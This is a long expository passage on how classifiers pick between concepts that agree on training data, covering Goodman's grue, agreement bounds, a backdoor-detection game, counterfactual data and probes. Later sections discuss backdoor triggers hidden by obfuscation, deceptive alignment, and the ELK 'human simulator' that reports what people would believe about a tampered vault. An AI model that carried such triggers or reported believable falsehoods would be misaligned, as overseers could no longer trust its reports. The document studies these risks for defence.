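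The profit stories have a similar problem. Each one describes an AI's plan but ends before the AI carries it out, so the text alone may not show whether the company makes the money. Roger and colleagues used GPT-4's answer as the correct label. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs a definite answer, but it means the "truth" the classifiers have to find is partly GPT-4's judgment.

### When it is better not to choose

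Daniels and colleagues point out that developers can also keep all the heads and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A system could then act on the inputs where the heads agree and pass the others to a person.

Human review is worthwhile if it costs less than the errors it is expected to prevent. Suppose developers are 90% sure that the labelers meant the smile rule, an error costs $100, and a person can review an image for $5. Following the smile rule on an image where the rules conflict costs $10 on average, so review is cheaper. At 99% confidence, the average cost falls to $1, which is less than the cost of a review. Each review also produces a label that helps show which rule was intended, so the developers may soon be able to stop reviewing.

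If nobody can review the input in time, one output may be clearly safer. For the vault, missing a theft is presumably worse than a false alarm, so the system should report a diamond only if both heads do. This is the AND rule in the running example. All four rules output "happy" wherever AND does, so the classifier never outputs a false "happy", whichever rule the labelers meant. But it can miss images that should be labeled "happy". It misses half the conflicting images if the labelers meant the smile and the two kinds of conflict are equally common, and all of them if the labelers meant OR.

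These precautions all depend on the heads disagreeing on images where the two concepts give different labels. If both heads rely on the lettering, they will both output "happy" for a frowning face with the word HAPPY, and nobody will review it.

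## What if two concepts agree on every input seen so far and diverge later?

Reviewers and extra labels can help only after a conflict appears. Two concepts may agree on every input for years and then diverge on the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an extreme version of this problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*.

### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue". Choose some future date t. A thing is grue if

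- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

A green emerald examined before t is grue, and it will still be grue after t. An emerald first examined after t is grue only if it is blue, so neither emerald has to change color to be grue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the problem with a gemologist whose notebook lists only green emeralds, all examined before t. By the definition, every one of them is also grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue. Since t could be any future date, there are infinitely many rival hypotheses of this kind.

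Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on the words we start with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports that Goodman answered appeals to simplicity in a similar way, by arguing that what counts as simple depends on our language.

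Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have made many predictions with the word "green" and almost none with "grue". If two hypotheses have the same record of success, he prefers the one whose terms people have used more often in past predictions.

The main objection is that this describes a habit without showing that the habit leads to true predictions. People who had always talked about grue could use the same argument to predict blue emeralds. Goodman agreed with David Hume that no argument can prove inductive reasoning reliable, so he tried only to describe which inferences we accept. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) likewise stresses that the riddle is about which conjectures are legitimate, and that we may never be able to justify our expectations about the future.

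In 1969, W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing some properties helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some reason to trust "green". Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that Quine's argument doesn't show that other properties are useless for prediction. He discusses 2019 experiments with adversarial images, which contain changes that people barely notice but that make a network misclassify them. Networks trained only on such images still classified ordinary new images well. Networks seem able to make good predictions from features that people can't perceive or name.

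### What carries over to a classifier

The rule "follow the smile until time t and the word afterwards" fits the HappyFaces training labels as well as the smile rule does. Any candidate concept has variants like this, which differ from it only on inputs that haven't arrived yet. A network's architecture and pretraining make some rules easier to express than others, much as language does in Goodman's account.

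A classifier applies a fixed rule to its input, so it can't change its behavior at t unless something in the input reveals the date. Otherwise, it can only respond to something that first appears after t, such as a new style of lettering. A more realistic counterpart of grue would be "follow the smile, unless the letters are in a font that nobody used before 2027".

Developers can run a trained classifier on any image they can construct, so they don't have to wait for the new font to become popular. The emerald case is different because nobody can examine a future emerald now.

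Entrenchment is also better evidence about which concept labelers intended than about the color of emeralds, because people usually have familiar concepts in mind when they label, whereas an emerald's color doesn't depend on our vocabulary. Someone who labels faces "happy" almost certainly doesn't mean "smiling until 2030, and carrying the word HAPPY afterwards".

Entrenchment doesn't help with smile and word, since both are familiar. Goodman called a hypothesis in such a case "nonprojectible", meaning that it and a conflicting hypothesis both have support, no counterexamples and some untested cases, and neither is better entrenched. Entrenchment among people also doesn't show which concept a network learned, because the network may rely on features of the kind Buckner describes.

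### What past agreement does support

Suppose developers write down two candidates, apply both to n independent deployment inputs and find no conflict. The chance of this, (1 − r)ⁿ, equals 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

and it is lower still at any higher rate. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n. They don't need any labels for this.

With 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.03%, which allows up to 300 separating inputs in a million. That hardly matters for a photo library, but it could matter a great deal for a system that controls access to a vault. The developers would need about three million inputs without a conflict to bring the bound down to one in a million, and no number of inputs would bring it to zero.

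The same calculation works if one of the two rules is a trained classifier, as long as the developers finished training it before collecting the inputs. If its outputs match the smile rule on 10,000 images, it probably differs from that rule on less than 0.03% of images from the same source. But if face and word agreed on all those images, its outputs also match the word rule.

**Future inputs must come from the same distribution as past ones.** Someone could check 10,000 HappyFaces training images, find no conflict between face and word, and correctly conclude that r is below 0.03% on the source data. At that rate, a million images would contain at most 300 conflicts, but if r is 10% on the deployment data, a million deployment images would contain about 100,000. Grue is the extreme case, where r is 0 before t and 1 afterwards.

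A limited shift does less damage. If no input becomes more than twice as probable as before, as in the setting that Ben-David and Urner studied, r can at most double, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.06%. This bound doesn't apply if combinations that had no chance of occurring before begin to appear.

**The developers must write down both candidate rules before they look at the inputs.** Otherwise they could pick a rule that agrees with the smile rule on the 10,000 images they checked and gives the opposite label on every other image, like the one that would make Rejectron abstain on every new image.

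Developers can compare one rule with K alternatives if they list all of them in advance. The chance that a particular alternative with disagreement rate r survives n inputs is at most e^(−rn), so the chance that any such alternative survives is at most K times that. Setting this to 5% gives

r = ln(20K)/n.

With 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.07% for 63 alternatives and 0.17% for a million. The bound therefore stays small even for a long list, but a person still has to think of the right alternative.

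For an infinite class of rules, the bound depends on the class's VC dimension, d. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard result of this kind. With 99% probability, every rule in the class that agrees with a given rule on n random inputs differs from it on at most a share of inputs of order (d/n) log(n/d). For d = 100 and n = 10,000, that expression is 4.6% before multiplying by a constant factor, or about 150 times the bound for a single pair. The result gives no useful bound when d is as large as n.

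### A game about detecting the divergence

Since past agreement can't rule out a later conflict, developers might try to catch the conflict when it happens. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game about *backdoors*, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. The game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
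2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from F. It must give x* a different label from f, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting f or rejecting f*. The defender also wins if the attacker's f* breaks the rules in step 3.

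The defender can read the complete description of the function and see its outputs on random inputs. But the defender never sees the other function, so it cannot simply compare the two.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee, if computing time is unlimited, is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where VC(F) is the VC dimension of the class and Θ hides a constant factor. Their full proof gives explicit constants. For VC dimension d, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and none can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always achieves 1/2. The next table applies these formulas to an ε of 0.03%, which is what 10,000 agreements leave open, and to an ε of one in a million:

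| VC dimension | ε | Some defender wins at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 55% | 98.5% |
| 100 | One in a million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | One in a million | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the defender can do no better than guess. The VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of parameters, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for large networks unless ε is extremely small.

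### How voting exposes the altered input

The defender's method is to predict what the original function would output on the suspicious input, without trusting the function that arrived with it. Call that function f′ and the input x′. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and label them with f′, where m is about 1/(5ε).
2. Use only these labeled examples to predict the label of x′. A known prediction method has an error rate of at most d/m.
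3. Repeat this many times with new examples, and reject if most of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

If f′ is the altered function, some of the examples may carry altered labels, so m can't be too large. Each example has probability at most ε of being one the attacker changed, so a set of about 1/(5ε) examples contains a changed one with probability at most 1/5. Most of the votes therefore use only unchanged examples, and those votes usually give the original label of x*, which differs from f*(x*).

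For d = 100 and an ε of one in a million, m is about 200,000 and the prediction method is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. The defender's overall chance of losing is at most about 3d/m, or 0.15%.

This works because a small ε forces the attacker to choose an unusual function, since most functions in F that resemble f* give x* its original label. But a class of VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. If the attacker uses those inputs and f is equally likely to be any of the labelings, the defender learns nothing about the label of x* from the labels of the other inputs, and can't tell the altered function from a possible original. So no defender can do much better than the theorem's guarantee.

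### Why the trigger has to be random

The attacker must commit to f before the game draws the trigger. Christiano and colleagues show why with the class of rules that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, which has a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs. Because f is chosen first, it almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so f* has to be the rule that outputs 1 there. The defender will almost always win by rejecting whenever the function outputs 1.

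If the attacker instead sees x* before choosing f, it can choose an f that marks x* and an f* that marks some other random input instead. In effect, the attacker starts with a backdoored function and removes the backdoor. The two functions differ on only two inputs in a million. Whether the defender receives f or f*, it gets a rule that marks one random input, together with a second random input, so it can't tell which function it has and wins half the time. The theorem would have guaranteed a win rate above 99.99%.

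Smile and word are more like this second version. They diverge on particular kinds of images rather than at random points, and neither was made by altering the other. A high score in the game can be misleading here. Suppose the game uses the four face-and-word rules, a disagreement rate of 10% with both kinds of conflict equally common, and an ε of 10%. In 90% of games, the trigger is an image whose face and word match, so the attacker has no rule that changes its label. A defender who always accepts therefore wins 95% of the time without detecting any conflicts. No defender can guarantee more, because when the image shows a conflict, the attacker can make the two cases look identical.

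### Limits on practical defenders

The prediction method in the voting argument takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm to produce the votes. The converse fails, at least in a theoretical model where every program can consult a shared random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but that no efficient algorithm can learn.

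Under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all circuits of polynomial size. The attacker can change the output on a single input and then *obfuscate* the circuit, rewriting it so that its code doesn't reveal the change. Because ε is so small, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, so the only obstacle is limited computing time.

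Some defenders avoid learning altogether. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defender only needs to check how many tests the tree runs before it reaches an answer, because a change that affects very few inputs requires a long path in either the original or the altered tree. This approach depends on being able to read how the function computes its output.

Attackers who can only supply training labels have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if training on some number of labeled examples installs a trigger rule in a model, a defender with equally many labeled examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. In tests on four language models, both attacker and defender succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both performed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

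This offers little reassurance about ordinary training under complete confounding, even though concepts there also reach the network through labeled examples. The theorem requires the defender's and the attacker's examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is evaluated, and completely confounded training data contain no inputs that separate the two concepts. Kaneko also addresses only whether a defender can learn from examples of the trigger, and leaves open how to obtain them.

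Someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier by tampering with its training set. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives conditions under which a learner can either train a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. The learner must be able to calculate and minimize the worst error that any permitted alteration of the inputs could cause. This amounts to knowing the possible triggers in advance, much like having a complete list of candidates.

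### When the learned rule is to cooperate during training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to behave cooperatively when subtle cues suggest it is in training, and uncooperatively when those cues are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

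They point out that the analogy fails at the random trigger, because a real model's architecture and training data, rather than chance, determine where it diverges. The voting defender learns a new function from examples, but a similar learning process produced the deceptive model, so the new function might diverge on the same inputs. On the other hand, real developers can inspect the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

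### The reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two concepts that could diverge as an AI system becomes more capable. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a camera's video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

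Some of these actions might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict it correctly. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases, where a weaker AI runs the vault and people can be confident of the answers.

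Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in the room, this reporter looks up where the diamond is.
- The **human simulator** uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

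Wherever people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They diverge once the AI finds a plan that people misjudge. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe, because that is what a person would conclude. The human simulator is like a grue rule, except that it diverges when the AI's plans become too complicated for people to follow, rather than at a date t.

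The 3/n bound offers little protection here because the ten thousand agreements limit the disagreement rate only for the kinds of plans that the weaker AI produces. The stronger AI searches for plans that look good on camera, which include plans that fool people, so its search can favor the inputs on which the reporters disagree.

More labels could make matters worse. A person can look at an image where smile and word conflict and say which label is right, but a person who watches the doctored video of the vault will say the diamond is there. Training on that label rewards the human simulator. Even occasional mistakes in the original training labels do the same, because the human simulator reproduces them while the direct translator is penalized for the correct answer.

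Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. Their two broad approaches are to enlarge the training set so that the two reporters give different answers on it, and to add a *regularizer*, a term in the training loss that favors the direct translator even where the answers are the same.

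The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposed regularizer that rewards reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The direct translator should benefit, since its answers depend on facts that the camera doesn't show. But a dishonest reporter can earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks a situation that a person would consider consistent with the video, and answers as if that situation were real. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, this reporter is also simpler and faster than the direct translator, so adding a preference for simple or fast reporters would not exclude it.

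## Can synthetic inputs separate features that always occur together?

Developers can make their own image of a smiling face with the word SAD by changing the lettering on a training image of a smiling face. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that can request the label of any input they choose, and called such a request a *membership query*. In her poker example, a learner working out when one hand beats another can ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no.

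CAL can only request labels for inputs that have already arrived, so it depends on the disagreement rate r. With membership queries, a learner can construct one image of each of the two unseen combinations and request their labels. Those two labels can narrow the four face-and-word rules down to one, even if r is zero.

This turns passive observation into an experiment, because the developers set the face and the word separately. Suppose they make 100 images of each combination, and the classifier outputs "happy" this often:

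| | Word is HAPPY | Word is SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Face smiles** | 100% | 20% |
| **Face does not smile** | 90% | 0% |

Changing the word from SAD to HAPPY raises the share by 80 points for smiling faces and 90 for unsmiling ones. Changing the face from unsmiling to smiling raises it by only 10 or 20 points, depending on the word. The classifier therefore relies mainly on the word, although none of the four rules describes it exactly.

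This test needs only the classifier's outputs. Developers also need labels for the new images if they want to find the intended concept or train on those images.

A learner that can construct its own inputs may still need many queries. Angluin shows that learning single-point rules on strings of n bits may take 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries, which is over a million for n = 20. She also warns that a system may struggle to generate realistic cases, such as simulated X-rays with the features in question. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997), Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues later studied learning when some answers are missing or wrong.

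### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of which feature image classifiers follow. Shape and texture usually occur together in photographs, since most things shaped like cats have cat fur. Geirhos and colleagues used *style transfer*, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

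Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the four networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, so it wasn't following a pure texture rule. These percentages exclude a substantial share of answers that matched neither. All four networks had correctly classified the original object and texture pictures, so the errors don't come from objects or textures they couldn't recognize.

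Geirhos and colleagues also used synthetic images for training. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its original label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. By keeping the labels, the researchers decided that shape matters and texture doesn't. Someone who wanted to recognize materials could have labeled the cat with elephant skin "elephant".

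Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the main conclusion. They point out that the texture in the conflict images came with color and small pieces of shape, and that it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape. An earlier paper, *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), supports the point about backgrounds. It reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background faded in from plain white.

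Burgert and colleagues removed features instead of putting them in conflict. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and networks trained with more modern methods were also less sensitive to it. On satellite images, networks relied much more on texture.

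However, the two treatments weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture information, while shuffling left 18% of the shape information. This difference could explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. Burgert and colleagues report similar patterns across datasets with a blur that leaves about 35% of the texture, and acknowledge that no treatment completely removes one feature without affecting others.

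Removing one feature also doesn't show which feature a classifier follows when the two conflict. Suppose a classifier computes face + 2 × word, where each feature is +1 for happy, −1 for sad and 0 if removed, and outputs "happy" if the total is positive. If either feature is removed, it still classifies correctly using the other. So does a classifier that computes 2 × face + word. The two differ only on images where the face and word conflict, because the first classifier follows the word and the second follows the face. Developers who expect such conflicts after deployment therefore still need images that contain them.

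### Rewriting reviews to reverse their labels

Editing an existing input can supply a new input and its label together. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative movie reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive review of the same film.

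In the original reviews, "horror" helped predict a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each appeared with both labels. The workers knew which label to aim for, and each rewrite cost $0.65. The table gives accuracies on original reviews, then on edited ones, for three kinds of classifier:

| Training data | Linear, from word counts | Small recurrent network | BERT, a pretrained language model |
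|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0%, 51.0% | 79.3%, 55.7% | 87.4%, 82.2% |
| Twice as many original reviews | 85.1%, 54.3% | 80.4%, 59.6% | 90.2%, 86.1% |
| 1,707 original reviews and their edited versions | 83.7%, 87.3% | 81.5%, 92.0% | 88.5%, 95.1% |

Training on more original reviews barely improved the first two classifiers' accuracy on edited reviews, while adding the same number of edited reviews improved it greatly. Even without the added reviews, BERT lost much less accuracy on edited reviews than the other two did. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its earlier training had included text in which the misleading patterns didn't hold.

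The classifiers may have learned to recognize edited text. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that can tell them apart could fit the training labels while still relying on genre, by predicting labels from genre in original reviews and reversing those predictions in edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on unedited Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts. Training on original and edited reviews beat training on the same number of original reviews alone in 14 of 15 comparisons, which would be surprising if the classifiers had only learned to detect edits.

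Editors can also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) models an edit as a shift in an input's features. An ideal edit shifts only the features that determine the label, but real edits often shift just a few of them. For example, editors might always replace "captivating" with "mind-numbing" but leave a complaint about wooden acting untouched. The complaint then appears with both labels, like "horror", so the classifier can learn to ignore it even though it is relevant. Workers also often chose different edits. When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either changed.

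A language model can write the new versions instead. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used one to rewrite reviews more freely, and training on the results sometimes worked better than training on human edits. But the user still has to decide what to classify. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), participants labeled generated texts according to their own interpretations, and on a dataset about emotions they didn't agree strongly with each other.

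### Generators with separate parts

A generator, a program that learns to produce new inputs, would be cheaper than paying editors, but an ordinary one tends to reproduce the combinations of features in its training data. Sauer and Geiger (2021) show in *Counterfactual Generative Networks* that a standard generator can't produce green zeros if every zero in its training data is red.

They solve this by building the generator from separate parts. One part produces a mask m, which marks where the object is, another produces the object's texture f, and a third produces the background b. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

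image = m × f + (1 − m) × b.

The developers can request a different category from each part, such as a mushroom's shape, a barrel's texture and a whale's surroundings. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this allows a billion combinations.

Sauer and Geiger tested the method on three sets of handwritten digits. In training, color or texture strongly predicted the digit, but in the test images only the shape did. The generated digits carried the label of their shape. The table gives test accuracies, where guessing gives 10%:

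| Training data | Colored digits | Digits and backgrounds colored | Digits and backgrounds textured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plus generated images with the usual combinations | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Plus generated images with new combinations | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

In the middle row, which serves as a control, other synthetic images barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the new combinations.

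Images from the same generator can be used to train classifiers with opposite preferences, depending on which label developers choose for each one to learn. On ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger trained one output layer to predict the category of the shape and another to predict the category of the texture. On images from Geirhos and colleagues in which shape and texture conflict, the first chose the shape 54.8% of the time and the second 16.7%.

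Designing the separate parts also requires knowing which features to separate. To keep shape out of the texture part for digits, Sauer and Geiger made it rearrange small patches at random. For ImageNet, they added a network that other researchers had trained on 10,553 images to find the main object. They acknowledge that they assume the causal structure is known, and that medical images may not divide clearly into object and background. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) similarly objects that the fixed design doesn't carry over to data with an unknown number of factors. For the face-and-word images, someone would have to design one part for mouths and another for lettering.

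### Where a generator gets its information

By the two-worlds argument, images from a generator trained only on the source images can't show which concept was intended. A generator that learned the source distribution perfectly would never produce a combination of features missing from it. New combinations have to come from somewhere else, such as other training data, a built-in assumption that features combine freely, or human instructions.

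*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to be a counterexample. The researchers trained *diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on three datasets with complete confounding. The models had no other training images and no list of features, yet they produced unseen combinations, such as hearts in a color that hearts never had in training.

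The number of new feature combinations and the quality of the images depended on when training stopped. Early on, the models produced many new combinations but poor images. In a later stage, which Scimeca and colleagues call "originative", they produced fewer new combinations but better images. With still more training, they reproduced the source data almost perfectly and rarely produced new combinations.

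New combinations are therefore errors in modeling the source distribution, and the network's design makes some errors more likely than others. The network probably learns to draw shapes and colors before it learns that they always match. This tendency is also a built-in assumption, though an implicit one. It won't necessarily recombine the features people care about, since a network could just as easily join the left half of one face to the right half of another.

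Scimeca and colleagues then trained groups of 100 classifiers to disagree on 3,000 generated images. They counted a classifier as following a feature if it predicted that feature more accurately than the others on images where the features varied independently. The table shows the share that still followed the easiest feature, using the most successful disagreement penalty in each case:

| Dataset and easiest feature | Ordinary training | Disagreement on generated images | Disagreement on real images with new combinations |
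|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes; color | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| Faces; ethnicity | 100% | 77% | 62% |
| Celebrity faces; pale skin | 100% | 91% | 86% |

Scimeca and colleagues describe the method as sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts, but most of the classifiers still relied on the shortcut. Accuracy on images like the training data also fell, from 86% to 65% on average for the celebrity faces. Using real images with new combinations of features didn't work much better on two of the datasets, so the disagreement training may have contributed as much to the poor results as the generator did.

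Scimeca and colleagues also chose the strength of the disagreement penalty using real images in which the features varied independently. Developers who face complete confounding don't have such images.

The next table shows what each method relied on:

| Work | Source of the new combinations | Source of their training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | The researchers' choice to combine shape and texture, and a style-transfer method based on networks trained on other images | The photograph's original label |
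| Kaushik and colleagues | Instructions to editors and the editors' understanding of reviews | The label the editors had to aim for |
| Howard and colleagues | A language model trained on other text | The sentiment the researchers requested |
| Sauer and Geiger | A design with separate parts and, for ImageNet, a network trained on other images | The category requested from the chosen part |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Tendencies of a partly trained network | None; the classifiers only had to disagree |

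All five examples fit the claim about where new combinations come from, if unplanned tendencies count as built-in assumptions. But the claim doesn't cover what developers learn by using the images. They can learn something new about a trained classifier even from a randomly generated image, because the source data didn't include the classifier's output on that image.

### When an edit changes more than one feature

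An edited test image can mislead developers if the edit changes something they didn't mean to change. The risk is greatest for features that always occur together, because a generator trained on them may treat them as one. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast methods meant to change only the hair color in celebrity photographs also change the apparent gender. If a classifier's output then changes, developers can't tell which change caused it.

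*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that an earlier method, when used to make young women look old, put dark patches on some of their chins. Age and beards were correlated among the men in the data.

Much recent work tries to prevent such side effects. Many diffusion models have a single setting for how strongly an image should match all the requested attributes. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) that this exaggerates attributes nobody asked to change. They set the strength separately for different attributes, based on a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) combines a causal graph with a text-to-image model already trained on a large collection of other images. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the slow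 generation and poor image quality that had limited earlier attempts to correct classifiers with generated images.

These studies make controlled edits more practical, but they still require knowing what to vary, and they rely on other training data or on people who specify the features.

Checking that an edit worked is also hard. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) tests editing methods on tissue images in which cancer and the hospital of origin are correlated. To see what each edit changed, the researchers use a second classifier trained on the full dataset, where the two are not correlated. Scimeca and colleagues counted new combinations in a similar way. When two features are completely confounded, developers can't train such a classifier from their own data. Checking the images by eye works for hair color but may not work for subtle differences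 between hospitals.

### Artificial images and real behavior

Even an edit that changes only the intended feature can leave traces, such as a blurred edge around the new word. Developers can test for this by replacing HAPPY with another copy of HAPPY. If the classifier's output changes, it is reacting to the editing itself.

*3DB* (2021) produces the same conflict between shape and texture without style transfer, by rendering eight three-dimensional objects with seven kinds of animal skin, in many poses. Among images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original texture, changing the texture reduced accuracy by 90–95%. This makes it less likely that style-transfer artifacts explain the earlier results. But the drop in accuracy shows only that texture matters, not that the network would choose the texture's category.

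A network's feature preference on artificial images may still be a poor predictor of its performance on real ones. Burgert and colleagues cite research finding that neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicted how well networks generalized. They also cite evidence that training on restyled images can make networks more robust for reasons unrelated to shape. So where possible, developers should compare the results with a few real images in which the features conflict. For the face-and-word images, they could photograph a frowning person holding a sign that reads HAPPY.

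For some pairs of concepts, nobody can create an input that fits one but not the other. A program can draw a tumor-like shadow on a healthy person's X-ray, and a classifier's output will show whether it reacts to the shadow. But suppose developers want to distinguish "this patient has a tumor" from "this image looks as if the patient has a tumor". If the program generates the whole X-ray, there is no patient, so a doctor can only label what the image looks like. Training on that label would favor the second concept.

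The same problem arises for the diamond in the vault. Developers can simulate a theft with a doctored video, and they know the correct label because they removed the diamond themselves. An honest reporter and a reporter that simulates human beliefs should differ on these examples. But developers can only simulate the kinds of tampering they can think of, and the AI may find others.

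## Can a model's internals show which concept it computes?

Suppose one network computes 2 × face + word and another computes face + 2 × word, where each feature is again +1 for happy and −1 for sad. Both give the same output whenever the face and word match, so no number of matching images can distinguish them. But anyone who could read the weights would see that when the face and word conflict, the first network follows the face and the second follows the word.

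In a real network, though, the numbers aren't labeled "face" or "word". An image network may compute many thousands of *activations*, the intermediate values between input and output, and a feature can be spread over many of them. Researchers therefore have to locate a feature and then test whether the output depends on it.

### Probes, concept vectors and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a feature from a network's activations. To train a smile probe, researchers run the network on images of smiling and unsmiling faces, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe's weights to separate the two groups, without changing the network. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains information about smiling.

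The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, called a *concept activation vector*. TCAV, a method from 2018, uses this direction to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept. Its measure is the share of a class's images whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

An *intervention* changes some activations and lets the network finish its computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the effect of an activation a on an output quantity m as

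IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean),

where do(a = a_patch) means that they replace a with the value it takes for another input. In their example, a language model reads "The teacher", and m measures how strongly it favors "are" over "is" as the next word. If m rises a lot when they give one neuron the value it has for "The teachers", that neuron influences the choice of verb.

The same operation distinguishes the two networks above. We give each network a smiling face with the word HAPPY, then replace the word activation with its value from an unsmiling face with the word SAD. The first network's total is 2 − 1 = 1, so it still outputs "happy". The second network's total is 1 − 2 = −1, so it switches to "sad". Both images come from the source data, but the intervention creates a conflict between the face and word activations that no source image produces.

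### A feature can be represented without being used

Each of these networks represents both features, so a smile probe and a word probe would both be perfectly accurate on either network. The networks differ only in how heavily the output weights each feature, so an accurate probe doesn't show that a network uses the feature being probed.

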